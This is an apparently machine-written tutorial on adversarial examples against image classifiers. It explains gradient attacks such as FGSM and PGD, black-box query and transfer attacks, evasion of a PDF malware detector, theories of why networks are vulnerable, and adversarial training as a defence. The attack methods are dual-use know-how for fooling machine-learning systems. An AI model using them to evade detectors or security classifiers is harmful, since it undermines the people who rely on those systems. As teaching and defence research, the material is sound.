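# Adversarial examples: how gradients are used to build small deceptive changes, with and without access to the model, and why the problem persists

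## What an adversarial example is and what an attacker can know

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known cases are photographs. A person sees the same dog in the original and the altered copy, but an image classifier labels the original a dog and the copy an ostrich. Researchers coined the term in 2013 for inputs with changes too small to see. Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, describe how its meaning then widened to any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, though much of the research still concerns small changes to inputs that a model would otherwise get right.

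An input counts as adversarial because an adversary supplied it, not because the input itself is special, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) stress in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Only the attacker intends to deceive. A network that wrongly labels a picture "ostrich" is running the same arithmetic as on any other picture. Visible stickers on road signs and printed patches can also fool classifiers, but they are a different kind of attack. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, place such patches outside the usual definition, which limits the size of the change.

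### One gradient for training, another for attacking

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of tiny colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue brightness, for a total of 3,072 values. Image files store each brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1.

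We call this list x. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, write the classifier as a function f(x; θ), where θ stands for the weights, the numbers set during training. The function produces one score per class. A final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the model's answer.

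The loss, L(x, y), measures how wrong the output is for input x and label y. For classifiers, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to y. If the model gives the right class a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it gives 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

A gradient is a list of rates of change, and anyone who has the whole function can compute two of them from the same loss. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. The image and its label stay fixed, the training program moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and it repeats this over a great many images. An attacker freezes the weights and takes the gradient with respect to the input instead. For a CIFAR-10 picture this input gradient, written ∇ₓL, has 3,072 entries, one for each brightness value. A positive entry means that brightening that value raises the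 loss, a negative entry that darkening it does. For a small change δ to the image,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + ∇ₓL(x, y) · δ

where the last term multiplies each entry of the gradient by the change at that position and adds up the products. So the attacker needs no special machinery. The routine that computes gradients for training also shows, value by value, which way to push a picture to make the model more wrong.

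### The attacker's problem

An attacker who wants any wrong answer at all runs an untargeted attack. The task is to find a perturbation δ that solves

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the true label, ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation and ε is the budget, the largest size allowed. The attacker climbs the loss by gradient ascent, and wins once the model's answer differs from y. In a targeted attack the attacker first picks a particular wrong label t and then descends:

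minimise L(x + δ, t) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This attack succeeds only when the model outputs t. Getting an image of a cat classified as a dog is therefore a stricter requirement than getting it classified as anything other than a cat. Security researchers sometimes call the untargeted version "error-generic" evasion and the targeted version "error-specific" evasion, as *Wild Patterns* (2017) does. In both versions, the altered pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1 for the result to be a valid image. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step towards a solution, and projected gradient descent takes many small ones.

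The size of δ is commonly measured in two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of δ. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares robust models under the budgets that have become standard: 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

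A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each brightness value by at most 8 of its 255 steps. A pixel with red, green and blue values of 120, 64 and 200 could become 128, 56 and 208, a slightly different shade of the same colour. But the attacker may do this to every pixel at once. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture move by the full 8 steps, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An attacker with that ℓ2 budget could move every value by little more than 2 steps, or a single value by 127.

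### A norm is a stand-in for human sight

Nobody has a formula for "looks the same to a person", so researchers use a norm to measure the size of the change instead. The reasoning, set out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), is that a small enough change cannot alter what the picture shows, so a model that changes its answer must be wrong.

Pixel p-norms match human perception poorly. Rotating a photograph by a degree or two changes many pixel values a lot, so the norm is large even though hardly anyone would notice the change. Removing a few important edges can change what people see while the norm stays small. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives both examples. The behavioural study in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that none of these norms fits human perception.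 Of the 32 papers surveyed in that paper, 27 used them, and half of those did so because other papers had. Learned measures of visual similarity agree better with human judgment, but *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) shows that imperceptible perturbations can reverse their results too.

Gilmer and colleagues raise the stronger objection that many real attackers don't need to be subtle. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can get past an automated copyright filter by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, and viewers will put up with it. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets are "highly limited" as a description of real threats, but defend them on the grounds that a model that fails against even tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones. That seems right, but a model that withstands changes within a budget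 of 8/255 may still misclassify a rotated image.

### The discovery in 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name, in a paper that they posted on 21 December 2013. They set up the problem the other way round from the formulas above. Instead of fixing a budget and pushing the loss as far as it would go, they chose a wrong label t and looked for the shortest perturbation, in ℓ2 length, that would produce it. An exact answer is out of reach for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the two things they cared about,

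c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t)

and varied the weight c in search of a small perturbation that still worked. Their optimiser was L-BFGS, a general-purpose routine that uses the gradients from its recent steps to estimate how the function curves, and so chooses better steps than plain gradient descent. A "box constraint" kept each pixel value between 0 and 1.

The attack worked on AlexNet, the network whose record result on ImageNet in 2012 had started the boom in deep learning. Szegedy and colleagues made it answer "ostrich" for unrelated pictures, with an average distortion of 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, or less than two brightness steps out of 255. Random noise did far less damage. A network still recognised about half of a set of handwritten digits under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but it got none of the much fainter adversarial digits right. The direction of the change therefore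 matters far more than its size. Surprisingly, the same altered image also often fooled other networks with different architectures or training data, a result that *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) lists among the main findings.

Gradient-based evasion had a second, independent origin in computer security. Biggio, Corona and colleagues published *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* in 2013. Spam filters had faced evasion for a decade, but earlier analyses covered only simple classifiers. The new attack could follow the gradient of any differentiable classifier, moving the sample back to the edge of the allowed region whenever a step took it too far. In a test on handwritten digits, the attack altered a "3" until the classifier labelled it a "7", though the image only weakly resembled one.

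Biggio and colleagues' main target was a detector of malicious PDF files that counted keywords in the file. Deleting parts of a PDF tends to break it, so the attack could only add keywords. Against a linear classifier, 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough. The change didn't have to be invisible, since the file only had to remain malicious. Neural networks at first appeared much harder to fool because their output was nearly flat over large regions, where the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled. The attack made progress again when Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the file towards the features of harmless ones.

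### Four levels of access

Everything so far assumes that the attacker can compute the input gradient. Some attackers can't, and they work around this in different ways.

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, and can compute the gradient exactly. Few outsiders have this much access to a commercial system, but anyone has it to a model whose weights are public. Defenders test against white-box attackers because they follow a principle from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the system and keep only a replaceable key secret. Carlini and colleagues point out that a defence that holds against an attacker with full knowledge also holds against one who knows less, but not necessarily the reverse. They extend the assumption to the defence itself, so a proper test uses an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of how that defence works.

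The other three levels are all black-box. An attacker who cannot even see the target's answers can train or download a surrogate model, run a white-box attack on it, and hope that the result transfers to the target. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) calls this extreme "no-box". In 2013, Biggio and colleagues tried a less restricted version, in which the attacker could get labels from the target. They trained a surrogate on only 100 files labeled by the target and evaded the detector almost as often as with full knowledge.

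Some systems return scores along with their answers, for example "dog, 87 percent". An attacker can then run a query attack, which estimates the gradient by brightening one value slightly, sending the image in, and noting how far the score moves. Repeating this for every value takes more than 3,000 queries to estimate one gradient for one CIFAR-10 picture, so much of the skill lies in using fewer.

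The hardest case for an attacker is a system that returns only its final label. Almost every small change leaves the label as it was, so there is no slope to measure. The attacker can instead start from an image that the model already gets wrong and move along the boundary between the right and wrong answers, staying on the wrong side, to look for a point close to the original image. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls attacks that use only labels "decision-based" and those that use scores "score-based". It reports that recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

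### Two measures of success

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker succeeds, and a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the label the attacker chose. Papers on defences usually report robust accuracy next to clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered images.

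The most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel lists under the 8/255 budget has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. The attack therefore turned about 18 of every 100 answers from right to wrong, or about a fifth of those that had been right. Counting every wrong answer on an attacked image, including those the model would have got wrong anyway, gives a success rate of nearly 25% for the same experiment. Differences in the attacker's access or goal distort comparisons far more, and *Physical AI* (2026) warns against comparing success rates at all when either one differs.

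Measured robust accuracy can also be too high. It is meant to describe the worst case within the budget, which random testing is unlikely to find. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion. Evaluators therefore have to search for failures, and because a search can miss some, the measured figure is an upper limit on the true one, and a stronger attack can only lower it. To make the figures comparable, *RobustBench* (2020), the public ranking from which Bunzel took these models, runs the same set of white-box and black-box attacks, called AutoAttack, on each entry and invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks that find more failures.

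## One gradient step: the panda classified as a gibbon

The 2013 attack ran an optimiser for many rounds on each picture. A year later, three Google researchers, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, introduced an attack that needed only one gradient per picture. The best-known example in their paper, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, is a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, labelled correctly. After they moved the values in the picture up or down by one step out of 255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record, GoogLeNet classified it as a gibbon, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

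They called this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and used it to argue that adversarial examples arise because networks respond almost linearly to their inputs, so small responses to many thousands of inputs add up. The attack is still in use. The explanation accounts for part of the phenomenon, and researchers have argued since 2016 about how much.

### Why the step follows the sign of the gradient

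A small change δ raises the loss by about ∇ₓL · δ. With g as shorthand for the gradient ∇ₓL, and n input values, the rise is

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

An ℓ∞ budget limits each δᵢ separately, to the range from −ε to +ε, so the attacker can choose each one without regard to the others. Where gᵢ is positive, the largest product comes from δᵢ = +ε. Where gᵢ is negative, it comes from δᵢ = −ε. Either way that term adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss. The best perturbation is therefore

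δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|.

Keeping only the signs of the gradient's entries, and not their sizes, makes fuller use of an ℓ∞ budget. Suppose the gradient for three input values is (0.3, −0.02, 0.5) and the budget is 0.01. The sign step is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01), which raises the loss by 0.0082. A step proportional to the gradient, scaled until its largest entry reaches the budget, is (0.006, −0.0004, 0.01), which raises the loss by only 0.0068. The proportional step changes the first two values by less than the budget allows, and an ℓ∞ budget doesn't permit a larger change to the third value in exchange.

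*A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) solves the same problem for the whole family of p-norms, and the best step depends on the norm. An ℓ2 norm limits all the changes jointly, and the best step is proportional to the gradient, with δ = ε∇ₓL/‖∇ₓL‖₂. If the limit is on the sum of the absolute changes, the best step puts the entire change into the single value with the largest gradient. The sign in FGSM therefore comes from the choice of norm, not from any property of neural networks.

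The linear approximation is exact for a linear classifier, so FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the size limit. In a deep network, the gradient can change over the course of the step, so a single full-sized step may miss a more damaging perturbation nearby.

### How 150,528 tiny changes add up

GoogLeNet reads pictures of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values. Replace the network with the simplest possible scorer, which multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the products. Let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01, and let ε be 1/255. An attacker who matches every change to the sign of its weight moves the score by

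150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

Now let a coin toss decide the sign of each change. Every value still moves by 1/255, but it now pushes the score up or down with equal chance, and most of the pushes cancel. The total behaves like the distance covered in a random walk. Its average is zero. The variances of independent steps add up, so the variance is n times that of one step and the typical size is √n times one step:

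√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

The aligned total grows with n and the random total with √n, so the ratio between them is also √n, here about 388.

If the score is the log-odds of "panda", meaning the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of everything else, a model that is 95% sure has a score of about 2.9. The aligned change lowers the score to −3.0, which corresponds to a probability of 5%, while the random change leaves the probability between 94.9% and 95.1%.

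Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, asked how much longer random noise must be than the shortest adversarial perturbation to change a classifier's answer. With d input values, a random perturbation typically has only about 1/√d of its length along the direction of that shortest perturbation, so it must be about √d times as long. They proved this for linear classifiers and for classifiers whose decision boundaries curve only slightly. On ImageNet the factor is about 400. In their example, an invisible adversarial change makes a network called VGG-F mistake a cauliflower for an artichoke, while random noise strong enough to cause the same mistake is clearly visible.

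The same paper covers an attacker who can search only a randomly chosen subspace of m dimensions. The factor then falls to √(d/m), so an attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum. Measurements on four trained networks came within about 10% of the formula on average. An attack doesn't need to find exactly the right direction, which helps explain why even a crude method like FGSM works.

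*Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and Lee, 2022) compared aligned and random changes of the same size on 200 ImageNet pictures. Four networks classified 81.8% of the unchanged pictures correctly on average. Moving each pixel value up or down at random by 0.02 did not change their decisions. When the directions came from a gradient attack on one of the four networks, average accuracy fell to 63.3%. It fell to 13.2% when they came from an average over 270 other networks.

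### What one step did to the classifiers of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues ran most of their tests on MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. Their budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, much more than in the panda picture. They considered this acceptable because each MNIST pixel is in effect either ink or no ink, and people read the altered digits easily. Confidence in the table is the average probability that a model gave to its wrong answers.

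| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier, no hidden layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network, no hidden layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A maxout unit computes several weighted sums and passes on the largest, so a maxout network is made of linear pieces. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to rescaled images whose values have a standard deviation of about 0.5.

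Unlike the other models, the RBF (radial basis function) network had almost no confidence in its many mistakes on adversarial examples, whereas its average confidence on clean digits was 60.6%. Its units respond only to inputs close to a learned centre, and the response fades in every direction. This fits the idea that linear responses cause the problem, because a linear unit's confidence keeps rising as an input moves further in its preferred direction. But the limited response of RBF units also makes them generalise poorly, and attempts to train deeper versions ended in high error even on the training set.

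*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* also tested rival explanations, including the idea that networks are merely unused to disturbed images. If that were so, training on noisy images should help. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one maxout network with ε randomly added to or subtracted from every pixel, and another with noise spread evenly between −ε and +ε. Their error rates under FGSM were 86.2% and 90.4%, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. As the worked example shows, random noise hardly moves the score, so training on it almost never exposes a network to the change an attacker would make. Training on FGSM examples did help, and it was the beginning of adversarial training.

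Twelve maxout networks, each trained from a different random start, evidently had much the same weakness, so having them vote gave little protection. The ensemble got 91.1% of the examples wrong when the attack targeted the whole group, and 87.9% when it targeted only one member.

The third test compared the wrong guesses of different kinds of model. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that all these networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. If so, a linear model should predict a deep network's mistakes. They used a deep maxout network to make adversarial digits, then showed them to a softmax classifier and an RBF network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same digit 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%.

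The gap between the two figures supports the hypothesis, but the lower figure is harder to reconcile with it. A random choice among nine wrong digits would agree about 11% of the time, and the RBF network, the least linear model in the test, agreed far more often than that. Goodfellow and colleagues inferred that it too has a strong linear component. Another explanation may be that some digits look alike, so any model that has learned digits tends to mistake a damaged 4 for a 9. Goodfellow's team conceded that their hypothesis leaves some of the maxout network's errors unexplained, including some that other models also make.

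### Is near-linear behaviour enough?

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues suspected that extreme nonlinearity caused adversarial examples. They compared adversarial inputs to the rational numbers, which are vanishingly rare among the real numbers yet lie arbitrarily close to every one of them. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from a short calculation that linear behaviour in many dimensions is sufficient. If a linear score has n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by ε in the direction that raises the score raises it by εmn. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even when the change to each pixel stays the same.

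Deep networks are not linear, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. The most common, the ReLU, leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a digit steadily along the FGSM direction and recorded a maxout network's ten class scores, the scores followed nearly straight lines. The network misclassified the digit across one wide, unbroken stretch rather than in scattered pockets.

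Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed the calculation. A larger picture increases εmn, but it also increases the original score, which is a sum over the same n values. If both grow in proportion, the perturbation is no more dangerous. They tested this with a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s, once on the original 28 × 28 digits and once on copies enlarged to 200 × 200. To make it misclassify 99% of the digits, they needed perturbations with ℓ2 lengths of 4.6 and 31, respectively. Spread over all the pixels, both come to about 0.16 per pixel, so the attack was no easier with more than fifty times as many pixels.

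Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, reached a different result for deep networks. They first corrected the 2014 argument. Before training, engineers set the weights to a typical size of about 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs, to keep signals from growing or fading between layers. The aligned change therefore grows with √d rather than d. In the worked example, the weights would be about 0.0026, and the aligned change would be 1.5 instead of 5.9. The random change would shrink too, so the ratio would stay at 388. They proved that the √d growth holds before training for almost all the standard architectures of the time. They then enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 to up to 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained a convolutional network at each size. Accuracy stayed the same, but vulnerability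 grew roughly with √d.

The two experiments probably don't contradict each other. Enlarging a picture adds nothing to what it shows, so a classifier could average the extra pixels and let its weights shrink as 1/d, and then size would not make it more vulnerable. The linear classifier on the enlarged digits behaved as if it did this. Networks with ordinary training didn't, but the effect of size weakened as adversarial training got stronger, and finally disappeared. So high dimension makes a classifier vulnerable if its weights don't shrink fast enough, which depends on its training.

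Tanay and Griffin's second objection was an example of a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs and no adversarial examples. They made pictures of 100 × 100 pixels in which the left half was random noise and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. Following its gradient from a picture in the black class turns the right half grey and then white, by which point the picture really belongs to the other class.

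They argued that adversarial examples result from the angle of the boundary between classes. Real images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. They vary a great deal along the sheet but hardly at all in some directions off it. A boundary can cut the sheet in the right place, and so classify the data correctly, while lying almost flat against it. Every image is then very close to the boundary along a direction in which real images hardly vary. Tilting the boundary this way barely reduces accuracy. In one of their calculations, the variance of the data is a million times smaller in one direction than in the other, and tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the label of only 0.2% of the images.

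Overfitting can cause such a tilt. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the black-and-white pictures with pure noise and retrained the linear classifier. With regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme weights, the boundary leaned by 3% of a right angle. Without it, the classifier fitted every corrupted picture, the boundary leaned by 97%, and the adversarial perturbations became faint and noise-like, much like those that fool GoogLeNet. They suggested that deep networks fail through a nonlinear version of the same process, but knew of no reliable way to regularise such networks to test the idea.

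This is a serious objection to the word "sufficient", and the black-and-white example alone disproves the claim taken literally. The objection weakens the rest of the 2014 account less. A tilted boundary can be perfectly flat, so near-linearity can still explain why one gradient step reaches the boundary, even if the boundary is so close for some other reason. Overfitting also does not easily explain the shared mistakes, since networks that had each overfitted in their own way should not give the same wrong digit. Later explanations attribute those mistakes to patterns in the training data, or to how networks represent many features in few dimensions.

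Evidence is mixed on how far the straight-line picture holds. For a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues could predict a network's vulnerability almost perfectly from the average size of its input gradient, even against a multi-step attack. But multi-step attacks are more successful than single-step ones, and the extra steps would gain nothing if networks were linear. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) counts this as evidence that local curvature matters. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) finds that vulnerability depends on dimension, but also that key assumptions behind the geometric theories fail in practice, so high dimension may not be the whole explanation.

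### A proof for networks with random weights

Mathematicians can prove that a short gradient step works on networks that have just been initialised with random weights and choose between two classes by the sign of a single output. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Shacham, 2020) began this line of work. It showed that following the gradient continuously for a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, where x is the input and d is its dimension, flips the answer of most random ReLU networks whose layers get narrower from input to output. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) showed that one step is enough for two-layer networks. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extended the single-step result to fully connected networks with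 more layers.

All these networks connect every unit to every unit in the next layer, but image classifiers are usually convolutional. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (February 2026) proved that, for any fixed input with values no larger than 1, a single gradient step flips the answer of a random convolutional network with a probability of at least 95%. The length of the step stays below a constant however many values the input has. For inputs whose values are mostly not close to zero, the length is again on the order of ‖x‖/√d. No method could flip the answer with a much smaller change, because even a random linear classifier typically has its boundary about that far away.

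The proof uses three lemmas. H(x) is the output, and a and C are positive constants that depend on the network's design.

1. The output is small: |H(x)| is at most a.
2. The gradient is large: ∇H(x) has a length of at least C.
3. The gradient changes slowly: anywhere within a distance of 2a/C from x, it differs from ∇H(x) by at most C/3.

Each lemma holds with high probability, and some arithmetic joins them. Suppose that H(x) is positive, so the attacker wants to push it below zero. By the second and third lemmas, the gradient keeps a length of at least C − C/3 = 2C/3 throughout the neighbourhood. Walking downhill for a distance of 2a/C therefore lowers the output by at least

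(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3

By the first lemma, the output starts at a or lower, so it ends at −a/3 or lower and the answer flips. For example, with a = 1 and C = 2, a walk of length 1 down a slope of at least 4/3 takes the output from at most 1 to at most −1/3.

This version follows the gradient as it changes direction, whereas a single step keeps to the direction of the first gradient. The full proof shows that the output still falls along that line at no less than two-thirds of the initial rate, so the same arithmetic applies.

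The third lemma, the hardest to prove, makes "nearly linear" precise. Daniely and Mehalel bound the change in the gradient by a product of three factors. One depends on the largest single entry in the gradients passed back from layer to layer, one on how far a layer can stretch its input, and one on how much the slopes of the units change within the neighbourhood. As pictures grow, the last two stay constant, but the first shrinks towards zero because the gradient is spread over more entries. So in this setting high dimension makes the network more nearly linear, which is close to the hypothesis in the 2014 paper.

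The theorem requires smooth activations (the functions that the units apply), which excludes the ReLU because its slope jumps at zero. Daniely and Mehalel expect similar ideas to cover the ReLU, but they haven't proved it. The number of layers must stay constant as the input grows, and the layers may not widen too much from one to the next. The constants in the full proof are also very loose. Even for a single convolutional layer, they guarantee only that the step is shorter than about 15,000, while a picture of 150,528 values between 0 and 1 has a length of at most 388. The theorem therefore describes how the required step scales as inputs grow, but it gives no useful bound for a photograph of ordinary size.

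Most importantly, the theorem is about networks with random weights. It shows that adversarial examples can occur without training data or overfitting, which is evidence against overfitting as the only cause. But a random network hasn't been trained to keep its boundary away from any inputs, and training could in principle do this. Measurements by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that ordinary training does so only partly. During training, the input gradients shrank on the training pictures but grew on the test pictures, and the gap widened with √d. A trained network may drift back towards the large gradients it started with on inputs away from the examples it has learned.

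## Many gradient steps: training a network against its own attacker

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, so it accounts for changes in the gradient that FGSM ignores. Earlier researchers had used versions of PGD, but *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the basis of a defence as well as an attack.

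Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of unaltered test pictures correctly. With a budget of 8/255, one FGSM step cut this to 32.7%, and 20 PGD steps cut it to 3.5%. A network of the same design, trained on PGD examples, classified 45.8% correctly under the 20-step attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) have since reached 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, also by training on PGD examples but with far larger training runs.

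### The attack, step by step

For an ℓ∞ budget of ε and a step size of α, PGD runs as follows.

1. Add a random number between −ε and +ε to every value in the picture.
2. Compute the input gradient at the altered picture.
3. Move every value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back onto the budget. Any value that has moved more than ε from its original goes back to exactly ε away, and any value below 0 or above 1 goes back to that limit.
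5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Restart from a new random point as often as time allows, and keep the result with the highest loss.

Steps 2 to 4 fit in one line, in which "clip" limits each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x + δ, y)), −ε, ε)

For example, suppose one brightness value starts at 0.500, with ε = 8/255 (about 0.031), α = 2/255 (about 0.008) and, for simplicity, no random start. The value must stay between 0.469 and 0.531. If its gradient entry is positive at every step, it moves to 0.508, 0.516, 0.524 and 0.531. A fifth step would take it to 0.539, but projection returns it to 0.531, where it stays while the entry remains positive. If the entry turns negative because the other 3,071 values have also moved, the next step lowers it to 0.524. FGSM would have moved the value straight to 0.531, with no later step to correct it.

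### Training as a contest between two optimisers

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Mądry and colleagues asked for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The inner maximisation is the untargeted attacker's problem for the current weights. In the outer minimisation, the defender chooses weights for which even the most damaging perturbation does little harm. If the bracketed maximum were small for a picture, no perturbation within the budget could fool the network on it, whatever method the attacker used. Computing that maximum exactly is infeasible for a large network, so adversarial training instead uses the best perturbation that PGD finds.

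The procedure takes a batch of training pictures, runs PGD on each with the current weights, and updates the weights on the altered pictures with their original labels. Each update changes the network slightly, so the attack has to start afresh on the next batch. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, say that training with an N-step attack typically takes N times as much computation as ordinary training.

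### Why the gradient at the attacked picture will do

To update the weights, the training program needs the gradient of the worst-case loss. The worst perturbation, δ*, depends on the weights, but the program does not have to calculate how. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that if δ* is unique, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary weight gradient at x + δ*, with δ* held fixed. This is because δ* already maximises the loss, so the tiny shift in δ* caused by a small change in the weights has almost no effect on the loss.

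An invented loss with one weight w and one perturbation δ shows how this works:

L = wδ − δ²/2

For w = 2, the worst perturbation is δ = 2. The worst-case loss for any w is w²/2, which has a slope of 2 at w = 2. Holding δ fixed at 2 and changing only w gives the same slope, as the theorem says it should. An attack that stopped early at δ = 1 would give a slope of 1, which has the right sign but is too small. One that ended at δ = −1 would give a slope of −1, and the update would raise w and increase the worst-case loss.

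Real networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions. ReLUs make the loss non-differentiable at some points, though training hardly ever lands exactly on one. More seriously, PGD may stop at a local maximum that isn't the worst point in the budget. Mądry and colleagues answer that the theorem still applies to an attacker confined to the region around that maximum. The update therefore repairs the weakness that PGD found, but it may leave another elsewhere.

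They also state that when several perturbations tie for worst, training can use any of them, but their proof doesn't establish this. It shows that a step up the gradient at one of them raises the worst-case loss. A step down need not lower it, because a step that lowers the loss at one of two tied perturbations can raise it at the other. The practical evidence is better than the theory, since the loss on attacked training pictures fell consistently during training.

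### A hundred thousand restarts

How close PGD comes to the true maximum loss matters for both the defence and the test. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, nearly at right angles to one another and about as far apart as random points within the budget. But their final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

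From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary, where "first-order" means using slopes but not curvature. The clustering makes it unlikely that PGD misses a much better maximum because of an unlucky start. But it is little evidence against a maximum that gradients don't lead to from any starting point, and such cases later turned up on MNIST.

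### What the trained networks could withstand

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with ε = 0.3 and 40 PGD steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10, they trained a standard ResNet, a type of deep convolutional network, and a version with layers ten times wider, both with ε = 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255. The table gives the accuracy of the MNIST network and the wide CIFAR-10 network.

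| Test pictures | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| White-box FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| White-box PGD, as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest white-box PGD | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD transferred from a separately trained robust copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The strongest attack used 100 steps and 20 restarts on MNIST, and 20 steps on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network of the same design scored 99.2% on unaltered MNIST digits but 6.4% under FGSM, so the defence made a very large difference on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded more than half the time, and the defence lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about eight percentage points.

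Attackers without access to the weights did worse, and their choice of surrogate mattered. The wide CIFAR-10 network was 64.2% accurate on PGD examples from a robust surrogate and 86.0% accurate on examples from an ordinary one, just below its clean accuracy. Robust training also made networks share fewer weaknesses. When PGD examples were transferred between two networks of the standard width, accuracy was 6.6% if both were ordinary and 57.7% if both were PGD-trained.

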